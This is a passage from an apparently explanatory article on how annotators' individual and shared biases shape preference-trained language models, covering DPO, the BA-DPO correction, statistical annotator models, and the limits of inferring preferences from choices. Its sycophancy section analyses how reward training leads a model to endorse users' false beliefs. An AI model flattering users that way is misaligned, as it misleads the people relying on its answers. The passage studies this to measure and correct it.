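Correlated errors also weaken the favourable half of the theorem. If those 101 voters are each right 55% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.1, the majority is right only about 62% of the time, roughly as often as a majority of nine equally accurate voters whose errors are independent.

Keeping the vote shares does less damage than keeping only the majority label. If 55 of 100 annotators choose the long answer, the majority label records only that it won. A reward model trained on all the votes learns a reward gap of 0.2 in favour of the long answer, which is still wrong, but only slightly.

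### When individual bias reaches the model

A language model normally answers without any information about who will judge the answer. Ferrara and colleagues use this to prove that no single policy can represent individual annotators' deviations from the shared bias. A policy can absorb the shared bias because it is a function of the answer, but the deviations depend on the annotator, who is not part of the policy's input. In their experiment, a correction with an extra term for each of the sixty annotators gave practically the same policy as a correction with one number for the whole pool.

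Averaging over many annotators answers much of the objection to population-level correction. If a developer trains one policy on many judgments and assigns annotators at random, annotators with biases of +1.5 and −1.5 contribute to the same scores and largely offset each other. The remaining error comes mostly from the curve's bend and is far smaller than the individual biases.

Annotators' biases cancel only if prompts are assigned to them at random. Suppose the developer corrects our pool so that its average bias is zero, but then sends all the programming questions to the first annotator and all the medical ones to the fourth. Each topic now has a single annotator, so a reward model can learn to add 1.5 points to long answers about programming and subtract 1.5 from long answers about medicine. With $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal policy's odds of giving a long answer are multiplied by 20 for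 programming and divided by 20 for medicine. Developers who send medical questions to doctors are deliberately assigning prompts by topic, and their models may learn doctors' habits along with their knowledge.

Individual bias also matters when a single label is used on its own. After the correction, the first annotator still picks the longer of two equally good answers 82% of the time, while the fourth picks it 18% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who received the comparison. This variation is mostly noise over a large training set, but it is a problem in a test set with one judgment per item, on a rare topic with a handful of comparisons, or when one person decides whether an answer counts as harmful.

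Annotators' ID numbers help predict their ratings, which suggests that a personalised model given a person's identity as an input can represent that person's deviation from the average. If a developer subtracts the pool's average and then fits a model to the first annotator, that model keeps a bias of +1.5. Personalisation is meant to keep this bias if the annotator simply likes long answers, but keeping it is a defect if the bias is a fault in the annotator's judgement.

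A change of annotators can have a similar effect on an ordinary model. If the first annotator leaves, the average bias of the other three is 0.5. A correction that still subtracts 1 then leaves a bias of −0.5, which replaces the preference for long answers with one for short answers. Unequal workloads can also make the correction wrong, because annotators who make more judgments have more influence on the reward model. If the first annotator makes half of all the judgments and the others share the rest equally, the average bias per judgment is 1.5.

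### How training enlarges a shared bias

Averaging does not cancel the bias that annotators share. This bias enters the reward model as a bonus $b$ for every answer with the attribute. Like any difference in scores, the bonus multiplies the ideal policy's odds of giving such an answer, in this case by $e^{b/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

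For our four annotators before any correction, $b$ is 0.78, which corresponds to a 69% preference for long answers. If the reference model gives long and short answers equally often, the ideal policy gives long answers 83% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$, and about 2,400 long answers for every short one with $\beta = 0.1$. Even the 3-point shift in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, from 50% to 53%, becomes a reward gap of 0.12, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the policy gives the preferred answer 77% of the time.

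Real training does not follow the formula exactly. In the signature experiment, Ferrara and colleagues started from a policy that used names typical of women 50% of the time and names typical of Black people 52% of the time. After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, their smaller model used them 96% and 99% of the time. Given the votes, the formula predicts more than 99.9% for both. It also predicts a greater change for the women's names, which the votes favoured more strongly, but the share of names typical of Black people rose more.

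The human judgments in MultiPref show that this enlargement can be uneven. Annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, almost exactly as much as length. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer on average, an increase of a third (a token is a word or a piece of one). But it raised the share of formatted answers by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs. A shared bias in the votes is therefore a warning that the trained model may also be biased, but the only way to find out how much is to measure the model.

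### Sycophancy

Unlike length and names, which are features of the answer alone, agreement with the user also depends on the prompt. A model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when preference training makes sycophancy worse.

Consider a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose the reference model endorses it with probability $p$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the answers that endorse the belief, and $m_0$ the average over those that don't, with each answer weighted by how often the reference model gives it. The ideal policy then changes the probability of endorsement by

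$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

Since everything else is positive, sycophancy increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. Suppose the reference model endorses the false belief 20% of the time, all endorsing answers score 0.5 higher than all corrections, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Endorsement then rises to 40%. If the reference model endorses the belief only 1% of the time, the same score difference raises endorsement to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely protected. However, the odds of endorsement are multiplied by the same factor in both cases, and harder optimisation would increase them further.

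When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), sycophancy increases if endorsing answers score higher on average than corrections. When optimization is strong, a few very high scores can reverse this result. Suppose all endorsing answers score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Sycophancy rises at $\beta = 1$ but falls at $\beta = 0.5$, because the policy then concentrates on the rare corrections that score 5. A few very high-scoring endorsements could similarly increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average.

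The other half of the theorem relates the scores to annotators' preferences. For each pair of an endorsing answer and a correction, there are some log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsement. If their choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average of these log-odds over all pairs equals the mean score of endorsements minus that of corrections. If the average is positive, the reward model therefore scores endorsements higher on average, and training will make the policy more sycophantic, at least when the training is gentle.

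Endorsing answers can win most of their comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average score. Suppose 80% of endorsing answers beat corrections 70% of the time, and the other 20%, which are perhaps grovelling, win only 2% of the time. Endorsing answers then win 56% of comparisons overall, but their average score is 0.10 lower than that of corrections. As with the four annotators, this happens because choices average as probabilities and scores average as log-odds.

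The link is weaker when choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the pooled choices of people with different biases generally don't. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds favour endorsement by 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that a large enough tilt in the average log-odds guarantees that the reward model will favour endorsement. For instance, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, any tilt above 0.22 is enough.

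To see how often such tilts occur, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored all the answers with public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the supportive answers scored higher on average.

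They then tested whether these tilts predict behaviour by generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the one the reward model scored highest, which is a simple way to optimise against it. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where support had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. Even if a model agrees with the user only 20% of the time, the best of ten answers will agree 89% of the time when agreeing answers always score highest.

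The prediction about direction is better supported than the figure of 30 to 40%. The supportive and corrective answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth, confidence or length, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to style. Some of the questions also have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The experiments start with finished reward models, so they test how scores affect behaviour but not how annotators' judgments affect scores, which the paper addresses mathematically. For evidence about annotators, the paper relies on Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

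Annotators might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If they share the belief, it should matter who writes the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. Nobody has tested this, but it shows how individual biases can turn into a shared one. If a pool is split evenly between the political left and right, and everyone judges the same randomly assigned prompts, their political biases largely cancel. If annotators judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, those on each side reward answers that agree with the views in their own prompts. The pool then has a strong bias towards agreeing with the user, even though it favours neither side on average.

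Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest sufficient penalty is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ when $m_1$ is larger, and zero otherwise. In the example where endorsement rose from 20% to 40%, the penalty is 0.5, which equals the advantage that endorsing answers had. Of all policies that are no more sycophantic than the reference model, the resulting one is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They did not test the correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply it, a developer must be able to recognise both false beliefs and endorsement, including endorsement by tactful omission. The penalty only undoes the increase in endorsement, so a reference model that endorsed the false belief 20% of the time will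 still do so after the correction.

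## Estimating and correcting each annotator's bias

Subtracting one number for the whole pool leaves the differences between annotators in place, so the next step is to estimate each annotator's bias separately. Statisticians worked on similar problems long before language models existed. Their models differ in which parameters vary by annotator and in their assumptions about the correct answer.

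In these models, when one answer is 1 point better than the other, the annotator who adds 1 point to every long answer picks the better one 88% of the time if it is the long one, 50% if it is the short one, and 73% if both are equally long.

### Error rates and severity

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of observers who record patients' conditions, even when the true conditions are unknown, as they often are. Their model uses the labels that several observers gave to the same cases, with the categories fixed in advance. It estimates the probability that each observer gives each label when a given category is the true one, and the probability that each case belongs to each category.

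The calculation starts with a provisional estimate of the true labels, such as the share of votes for each label, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rate. It then re-estimates the true labels, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call an answer harmful, and a third who is right 95% of the time calls it harmless. If the two categories are equally common, the probability that the answer is harmful is only 11%, so the model labels it harmless despite the majority vote.

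Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each item has one true category and that, given this category, annotators err independently. A shared bias violates the second assumption. If most annotators mistake length for quality, the model treats their agreement as accuracy and assigns a high error rate to the one annotator who isn't misled by length.

The model can roughly describe an individual's lean. Suppose its two categories are "long answer better" and "short answer better". When the gap is 1 point, our annotator's error rate is 12% in the first category and 50% in the second. But the model applies the 50% rate to every pair in which the short answer is better, even though this annotator would choose the short answer 88% of the time if it were better by 3 points.

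Annotators who give scores can also differ in strictness. Many-facet Rasch models, which are common in language testing, estimate this directly. They extend the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, and a "facet" is anything that shifts the score, such as the answer, the rater or the task. In a simple version with two facets,

$$\log \frac{P_k(y \text{ scores } s)}{P_k(y \text{ scores } s-1)} = q_y - \lambda_k - \tau_s$$

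where $q_y$ is the quality of answer $y$, $\lambda_k$ is the severity of annotator $k$, and $\tau_s$ is the difficulty of getting from a score of $s-1$ to $s$. The input is a set of scores with the raters' identities, and enough answers must go to more than one rater for the model to distinguish a strict rater from a weak batch of answers. It needs no answer key. It does assume that each answer has a single quality, so that apart from chance all raters would put the answers in the same order. For the three Bangla speakers who scored emojis, a severity term could absorb the difference between their averages but not their disagreement about which models were better.

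In a comparison, the same $\lambda_k$ counts against both answers and cancels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in a dataset on psychiatric practice. Eight clinicians rated the five possible answers to each of 57 deliberately ambiguous questions from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons, ignoring ties. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with two extra terms per annotator, an offset and a slope $\alpha_a$ that multiplies the gap between two answers. With a gap of 1 and no offset, a clinician with a slope of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with a slope of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The researchers assume that most such differences are legitimate, because some experts have stricter criteria than others. But a high slope could come from a decisive expert or from one who hasn't noticed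 the complications.

### Reliability and bias in comparisons

Crowd-BT, the model that Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed for crowdsourced rankings, treats such differences as differences in quality of work. It needs only the comparisons and the identity of whoever made them, and it estimates a score $s_i$ for each item and a reliability $\eta_k$ for each annotator:

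$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

An annotator with a reliability of 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with 0.5 chooses at random, and one with 0 tends to choose the worse item, which is informative once the model has estimated the annotator's reliability. Chen and colleagues aim to recover a "gold-standard ranking", so they assume the correct answer is the same for everyone and treat disagreement with it as error.

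A reliability parameter cannot describe our annotator's preference for length. At a gap of 1 point, even a perfectly reliable person picks the better answer only 73% of the time, so no value of $\eta_k$ can produce 88%, and 50% requires choosing at random. Suppose the long answer is better in half of the pairs and the short one in the other half. If the scores are already known, fitting Crowd-BT gives a reliability of 0.91 and a prediction of 69% for both kinds of pair. The annotator would appear fairly dependable, and the fit would not show the preference for length.

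Ferrara, Bonchi and three other researchers introduced a more suitable model, BARP, in 2024. BARP also needs to know which group each item belongs to. It estimates a quality score for every item together with the bias $\theta_k$ for every annotator. Comparisons within a group show quality without the bias, and comparisons between groups reveal the bias. With $\theta_k = 1$, BARP reproduces all three of our annotator's percentages.

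BARP assumes that each item has a true score that doesn't depend on who judges it, and that a person's bias is equally large for every item in the group. The first assumption is easiest to accept when the question has a factual answer. BARP's developers applied it to judgments of which of two people in photographs was older, and the estimates identified workers who tended to see men as older than women of the same age, or the reverse. Judgments of model answers usually can't be checked against a fact like age. BARP also ranks only a fixed list of items, whereas a language model has to produce answers that nobody has judged.

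### Putting the bias into the training loss

Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method that Ferrara and colleagues published in 2026, builds BARP's bias term into the training of a language model. For each judgment, let $y_w$ be the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. BA-DPO takes DPO's implied gap $u$ between the two and adds the annotator's bias $b_k$ before comparing the result with the actual choice:

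$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u + b_k)\big], \qquad b_k = \theta_k\big(\delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big)$$

The term $b_k$ is $\theta_k$ if only the chosen answer has the attribute, $-\theta_k$ if only the rejected answer has it, and zero if both or neither have it. Setting every $\theta_k$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. The term $Z(x)$ still cancels because the bias is added to the reward.

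Each judgment pushes the policy towards the chosen answer with a weight of $\sigma(-u-b_k)$, the probability that the model assigned to the opposite choice. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model and $u$ is zero, so in DPO every judgment has a weight of 0.50. In BA-DPO, if the estimated bias towards length is 1, a vote for the long answer has a weight of 0.27 and a vote for the short one 0.73. Votes in line with the annotator's bias change the policy less than votes against it because the bias makes agreeing votes more likely.

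Suppose this annotator judges 100 pairs that differ in length and picks the long answer 73 times. Those 73 votes have a weight of 0.27 each and the other 27 have a weight of 0.73 each, so they cancel and the policy learns nothing about length from them. If the annotator picks the long answer 80 times, the votes for long answers outweigh the others by about 7, compared with 30 under DPO. The policy can still learn that the longer answers were better, provided they won more often than the bias alone would produce.

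Training estimates the biases at the same time as the policy. Whenever an annotator picks answers with the attribute more often than the model predicts, their $\theta_k$ goes up. A preference that all annotators share could end up in either the bias terms or the policy, since the votes fit equally well either way. In these experiments, most of it went into the bias terms, which start at zero and have their own, much higher learning rate.

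That makes the result sensitive to training settings. Ferrara and colleagues quadrupled the policy's learning rate in a trial run with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights. The estimated bias towards women's names barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67, but the correction undid only 72% of DPO's shift for women's names, down from 93%, and 55% for names typical of Black people, down from 84%. This happened because the policy learned part of the bias before the bias terms had adjusted to account for it.

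A developer who doesn't know who made each judgment can use the pooled version, which estimates a single $\theta$ for everybody. With annotator IDs, one could give each person a free $\theta_k$, but each $\theta_k$ is then estimated from only one person's votes. For $m$ annotators with equal workloads, Ferrara and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent the average bias moves $m$ times more slowly than it does with a shared parameter, though the optimiser they used narrows this gap considerably. On MultiPref the free version undid only 17% of DPO's lengthening. It undid 16% when the researchers assigned the IDs at random, so the weak correction was due to slow learning rather than the annotators' identities. Their preferred individual version therefore estimates a shared bias from all the votes, plus a deviation for each person.

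### Sixty simulated annotators

The signature experiment tests the method on annotators whose biases are known. A fifth of its 7,177 pairs showed the same answer under two different names, which isolated the bias. Another two fifths showed two different answers under the same name or no name, which isolated quality, and the remaining pairs mixed both. Each pair received four votes. After training, the researchers asked each policy to sign its answers to 300 new questions and added up the probabilities it gave to names of each kind. The smaller model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one has 8 billion.

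| Policy | Women's names, smaller model | Names typical of Black people, smaller model | Women's names, larger model | Names typical of Black people, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.8% | 51.7% | 46.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| BA-DPO, one bias for the pool | 54.9% | 60.8% | 49.2% | 55.5% |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus deviations | 54.2% | 59.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |

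BA-DPO undid 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused. With the signatures removed, BA-DPO's answers scored about as highly as DPO's on a separate reward model.

The correction was weakest for names typical of Black people in the smaller model, where one group of annotators had the opposite bias. The pooled bias settled at 0.62 to 0.68, slightly below the 0.70 that the votes implied. Even a small shortfall matters because, with $\beta = 0.1$, leaving 0.04 of the bias in the policy multiplies the odds of such a name by about 1.5, raising its probability from roughly 52% to 61%.

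The signatures that the smaller model wrote were less balanced than these probabilities. Even before preference training, 79% of its signed answers had a name typical of Black people. Sampling discards unlikely continuations, and many of these names share an opening such as "La" or "Ta", so their combined probability kept them in while many separate white-typical names were discarded. DPO raised the share to practically 100%, and the pooled correction lowered it to 91%, which undid less than half of the shift. For women's names, the correction undid about two thirds of the shift. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because samples depend on a few popular names (Latisha, Latonya and Latoya made up 87% of DPO's signatures) and can't distinguish policies that are all close to 100%. That is a good reason to evaluate the method with probabilities, but a user of the model would see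 the samples.

The simulated annotators also follow exactly the equation that BA-DPO assumes. Success with them shows that the estimation works when the model of bias is right, but real annotators may not follow that equation.

### Real annotators and long answers

DPO training on the real judgments of MultiPref's 227 annotators lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens and the larger model's by 68. BA-DPO undid 45 to 51% of the increase in these two models, and about as much in a third model from a different family.

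Undoing half could mean that the correction is too weak, or that long answers really were somewhat better. To help decide between these, Ferrara and colleagues also measured what they call the held-out gap. They took votes that the policy had not trained on and checked how often its implied preferences matched them. The gap is the accuracy on pairs that differ in length minus the accuracy on all other pairs. A policy that has adopted the annotators' taste for length should do better on the first kind. These are the results for the smaller model:

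| Method | Average tokens per answer | Held-out gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 289 | n/a |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for the pool | 341 | 1.9 |
| BA-DPO, shared bias plus deviations | 335 | 0.1 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | 12.2 |

By this measure, BA-DPO removed nearly all of the smaller model's bias and about half or more of the larger model's, whose gap fell from 9.5 points to between 3 and 5. However, the gap may not be entirely bias, because pairs that differ greatly in length may also differ more in quality, which would make them easier for even an unbiased policy to predict. In a very similar set of runs, the smaller DPO policy matched 64% of the votes on pairs that differ in length but only 52% on the others. After the pooled correction, it matched 53% and 52%. The gap closed because the policy's accuracy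 on the first group fell almost to its accuracy on the second. The policy had stopped relying on length but had learned little else about what these annotators preferred.

R-DPO, a length correction by Park and colleagues, removed more of the added tokens than BA-DPO but overcorrected. It adds a fixed multiple of the difference in length to the gap between the two answers. This is the same form as BA-DPO with token count as the attribute, except that the developer chooses the size of the bias in advance. At a setting of 0.005 per token, a difference of 200 tokens counts as a bias of 1 point. The resulting policy agreed with slightly under half of the votes on pairs that differ in length, so it had begun to prefer short answers. At the published setting, which is four times as strong, its answers shrank to 138 tokens, far fewer than the reference model's, and more of them used Markdown formatting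 than under DPO.

Ferrara and colleagues tried only these two settings, and one weaker than 0.005 might well have brought R-DPO's gap close to zero. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a length penalty must reverse the bias, but it is a reason to estimate the penalty's strength from the votes instead of guessing it.

The other methods in the table address different problems. SamPO compares the same number of tokens from each answer, so a long answer can't build up a larger gap just by being long. Its policy still wrote longer answers than DPO's. Group-DRO gives more weight to the annotators or groups whose votes the policy fits worst. This doesn't correct a preference that nearly all annotators share, and in the signature experiment Group-DRO undid only 4 to 18% of the shift.

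EM-DPO tries to sort annotators into types and train a policy for each, but it put 54 to 58 of the 60 simulated annotators into one type. It undid 61% of the shift towards names typical of Black people, but only because its final mixture included a policy with the opposite bias. Ferrara and colleagues wrote their own versions of Group-DRO and EM-DPO, so other implementations might do better.

### Why the individual estimates don't change the policy

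The sixty individual deviations hardly changed the policy's signatures, but the estimates of each annotator's bias correlated with the true biases at 0.95 for women's names and 0.98 for names typical of Black people. They also improved predictions of individual votes. On new pairs whose names differed in racial association, the smaller model with a single bias for the pool predicted 65% of votes correctly. Using the individual estimates raised this to 75%, the same accuracy as using the true biases. For the group that leaned the other way, accuracy rose from 50% to 69%.

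These predictions use the annotator's ID, which the policy never sees. For the policy to contain the individual deviations, there would have to be some function $h(x,y)$ with

$$h(x,y) = \varepsilon_k\,\delta(y) \quad \text{for every annotator } k$$

For any answer that has the attribute, $\delta(y)$ is 1, so $h$ would have to equal every annotator's deviation. The deviations would then all be equal, and because they add up to zero, each would be zero. So no such policy exists unless all annotators have the same bias.

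So a developer who trains one model for everybody gains very little from knowing each annotator's bias if the annotators judge randomly assigned prompts, as they did in all of these experiments. Individual bias terms could help where annotators specialise by topic, since the policy can then learn their deviations, but these terms would be hard to estimate. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine the difference between two annotators' biases only if both have judged the same pairs, or if a chain of other annotators with pairs in common connects them. In each of these pairs, one answer must have the attribute and the other must lack it. Dividing the work strictly by topic leaves no such chain between specialists in different topics, so the developer would have to send some comparisons to people outside their specialty to estimate these differences.

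### Undeclared attributes and named people

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer has declared and that a program can detect in an answer. Leaving one out can weaken the correction for the others. When Ferrara and colleagues declared women's names but not names typical of Black people, the undeclared bias remained as strong as under DPO, and the correction removed only 28% of the declared one, compared with 89% when they declared both. The policy had concentrated its signatures on names typical of Black women, so the undeclared preference also sustained the preference for women's names. Real annotators may well have preferences that no developer has thought to declare, such as a liking for confident phrasing. The only real judgments in these experiments concerned length and formatting, so there is no evidence yet on how the method handles a social bias in real people.

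The individual estimates are more useful for examining the annotators, for example to flag a strong bias while work is still going on. They are less precise than the correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 suggest. Each simulated annotator made over 400 judgments, yet the three groups' average estimates for names typical of Black people were about a quarter to a third too small. In MultiPref, the average annotator judged about 80 pairs that differ in length. Even if the quality of every answer were known, 80 votes would locate a bias of 1 only to within about half a point either way. An annotator who always picked the longer answer has no finite estimate.

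Checking hundreds of people at once also guarantees some false alarms. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016) developed a way to limit false alarms when testing for position bias, the habit of clicking on the left or the right answer regardless of content. Their model gives each annotator a position term and assumes that it is zero for most people. They add decoy terms that resemble the real ones but have no effect on the votes, then use the number of decoys the procedure selects to estimate how many of the annotators it flags are false alarms. In simulations with 50 biased annotators out of 150, the method found nearly all of the biased ones, and about a tenth of those it flagged were unbiased.

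It flagged 17 annotators when applied to real judgments of people's ages. One was clearly biased, having clicked on the left all 63 times, and another had clicked on the right 48 times out of 80. Position bias is unusually easy to identify because the researchers placed the items at random, so a careful annotator should have no preference for either side. A preference for long answers is harder to classify as bias, because the annotator can argue that long answers are better.

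Estimating an annotator's bias towards names typical of one race would in effect score an employee or contractor for racial prejudice, and the score could be wrong. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating annotator IDs and estimated biases as personal data. A developer who only wants a less biased policy can avoid collecting either, because the pooled version needs no IDs and worked almost as well in these experiments.

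## Why the judgments alone cannot separate bias from preference

If annotators pick the longer of two answers 73% of the time, they may be biased towards length, or longer answers may be better. BA-DPO attributed most of this kind of preference to bias, but only because its bias terms learned faster than its policy. Ferrara and colleagues prove that no number of votes can distinguish the two explanations. We can tell from votes how much more one annotator favours an attribute than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is bias.

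### One set of choices, many explanations

Suppose that length adds nothing to an answer's quality, and that two annotators, Ana and Ben, have biases of 1.5 and 0.5 points towards long answers. When a long and a short answer are otherwise equally good, Ana picks the long one 82% of the time and Ben 62%. Now suppose instead that length makes an answer 1 point better, and that Ana's bias is 0.5 and Ben's is −0.5. The long answer's total advantage is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points for Ana and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for Ben, so they again pick it 82% and 62% of the time. If the short answer is 1 point better in other respects, Ana picks the long one 62% of the time and Ben 38% under either assumption.

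No other pair of answers would distinguish the two accounts either. Take any number $c$, add it to the score of every answer with the attribute, and subtract it from every annotator's bias:

$$\big(r(x,y) + c\,\delta(y)\big) + (\theta_k - c)\,\delta(y) = r(x,y) + \theta_k\,\delta(y)$$

The perceived scores stay the same, and so does the probability of every choice. Each row of this table therefore fits Ana's and Ben's votes equally well:

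| What length is worth | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Share of long answers from the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 12% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 95% |

The last column assumes that the reference model gives long and short answers equally often, that $\beta$ is 0.5, and that the policy learns what length is worth but none of the bias. A developer who thinks length is worth nothing should keep the policy giving the long answer 50% of the time, while one who thinks it is worth 1 point should train the policy to give it 88% of the time. More votes from Ana and Ben would only make the estimates of 82% and 62% more precise.

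In every row, Ana's bias exceeds Ben's by 1. On any pair, an annotator's log-odds of choosing the long answer equal the difference in quality plus that annotator's bias. The difference in quality is the same for both annotators, so subtracting Ben's log-odds from Ana's leaves only the difference between their biases. The theorem extends this to any number of annotators: all the best-fitting solutions have the same differences between annotators' biases. The solutions differ only in $c$ and in changes that raise or lower the quality of both answers in a compared pair equally, which don't affect any choice. The votes therefore determine the individual deviations $\varepsilon_k$ but not the shared bias $\bar\theta$.

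The subtraction works only if shared comparisons connect the annotators, as they normally do under random assignment. If the annotators fall into unconnected groups, each group has its own undetermined level.

Ferrara and colleagues say that an audit of the annotators does not depend on what the developer assumes about the common level. This is true of the annotators' deviations from that level, but finding the most biased annotator does require an assumption about it. Ana is more biased than Ben if length is worth nothing, but if it is worth 1.5 points, Ana is unbiased and Ben underrates long answers.

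### Three anchors

To pick a row of the table, a developer needs an anchor, an assumption from outside the votes that fixes how much of the shared preference counts as bias. Ordinary DPO's anchor is that every annotator's bias is zero, so the whole shared preference counts as quality.

By default, BA-DPO uses the reference model as its anchor, so the corrected policy should favour an answer with the attribute over the same answer without it exactly as much as the reference model did. This assumes that the reference model favoured the attribute by the right amount, but Ferrara and colleagues themselves call that amount an accident of pretraining. In their length experiment, the anchor may be even less suitable, because they had already fine-tuned the reference model on whichever answer most annotators chose in each comparison. These annotators usually chose the longer answer, so the reference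 model had probably learned some of their preference for length before preference training, and the correction leaves that part in place.

The estimate of shared bias that training settles on can also vary with the model. If every win of the longer answer counts as bias, the MultiPref annotators have a shared bias of 0.99. The pooled estimate settled at about 0.8 with the smaller model and 0.7 with the larger one, although the votes came from the same people. The theorem implies that we can't tell from those votes which of these figures is right.

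A developer can instead choose a target rate, such as signing half of all answers with women's names. If $p$ is the policy's current rate and $t$ the target, the necessary change in the attribute's score is

$$c = \beta\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

The larger reference model in the signature experiment used women's names 46.5% of the time, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a bonus of only 0.014 would raise that to 50%. After DPO, the same model used them 96.7% of the time, and it would take a penalty of 0.34 to lower that to 50%.

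Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the smaller model's DPO policy without annotators. They had the policy write signed answers, made copies whose signatures differed in one attribute, and trained on each pair in both orders, so that the data favoured neither name. The policy could then learn only a fixed offset in the loss. The offset they calculated lowered the probability of women's names from 96% only to 74%, because training ended before the policy had fully adjusted. With a larger offset to compensate, the average probability over three runs was 50% for women's names and 47% for names typical of Black people, and the quality of the answers hardly changed. In one of the runs, however, 69% of the signatures the policy actually wrote still had names typical of Black women.

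This anchor assumes that the attribute has a fair rate and that the developer knows it. One half seems reasonable for women's names, but for names typical of Black people, a developer could argue for either one half or the group's share of the population. Length has no obvious fair rate. A policy can also meet an overall target unfairly, for instance by signing recipes with women's names and programming advice with men's. The advantage of an overall target is that anyone can check whether the model meets it.

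The third possibility, which Ferrara and colleagues leave to future work, is to find a few judges without the bias. If a judge's $\theta_k$ is known to be zero, a developer can estimate what the attribute is worth directly from that judge's choices, and the theorem then determines everyone else's bias. The developer would need a great many of these choices. With 400 votes on pairs that differ only in the attribute, the estimated level would typically be off by about 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, that error multiplies the ideal policy's odds by 2.7, which turns a rate of 50% into 73%. An unnoticed bias of 0.3 shared by the trusted judges would turn 50% into 95%. The method also assumes that unbiased judges exist and that the developer can recognise them, neither of which the developer can confirm from the votes.

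### Preferences and irrationality in general

The same difficulty arises when inferring anyone's preferences from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and tries to work out what the person wants. The person is described by a reward function $R$, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour $\pi$. The planner contains all the person's rationality and irrationality. The observer knows $\pi$ and looks for a pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

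Any reward function fits the person's behaviour $\pi$, since some planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. More observation can't help, because the observer already knows all the behaviour. The practical risk is serious: whatever an AI system does on the person's behalf, some reward function fits the person's behaviour but has the system falling short by at least half the maximum possible amount.

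Occam's razor does not rule out absurd explanations of a person's behavior. It seems simpler to suppose that people roughly pursue what they want than that they ignore it and happen to act as if they were pursuing it. But when Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that at each moment the person wants to do precisely what they are doing. A third is that the person wants the opposite of what their behavior suggests and always chooses what is worst by their own standards.

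The argument needs only two steps. Write $K$ for the length of the shortest program, and $p_\pi$ for the planner that always produces $\pi$. Then, for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits the behaviour,

$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + \text{a little}, \qquad K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + \text{a little}$$

The left inequality holds because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour. The right inequality holds because describing a person who wants nothing and behaves this way takes hardly any more code than describing the behaviour alone. So no explanation can be much simpler than the one in which the person wants nothing.

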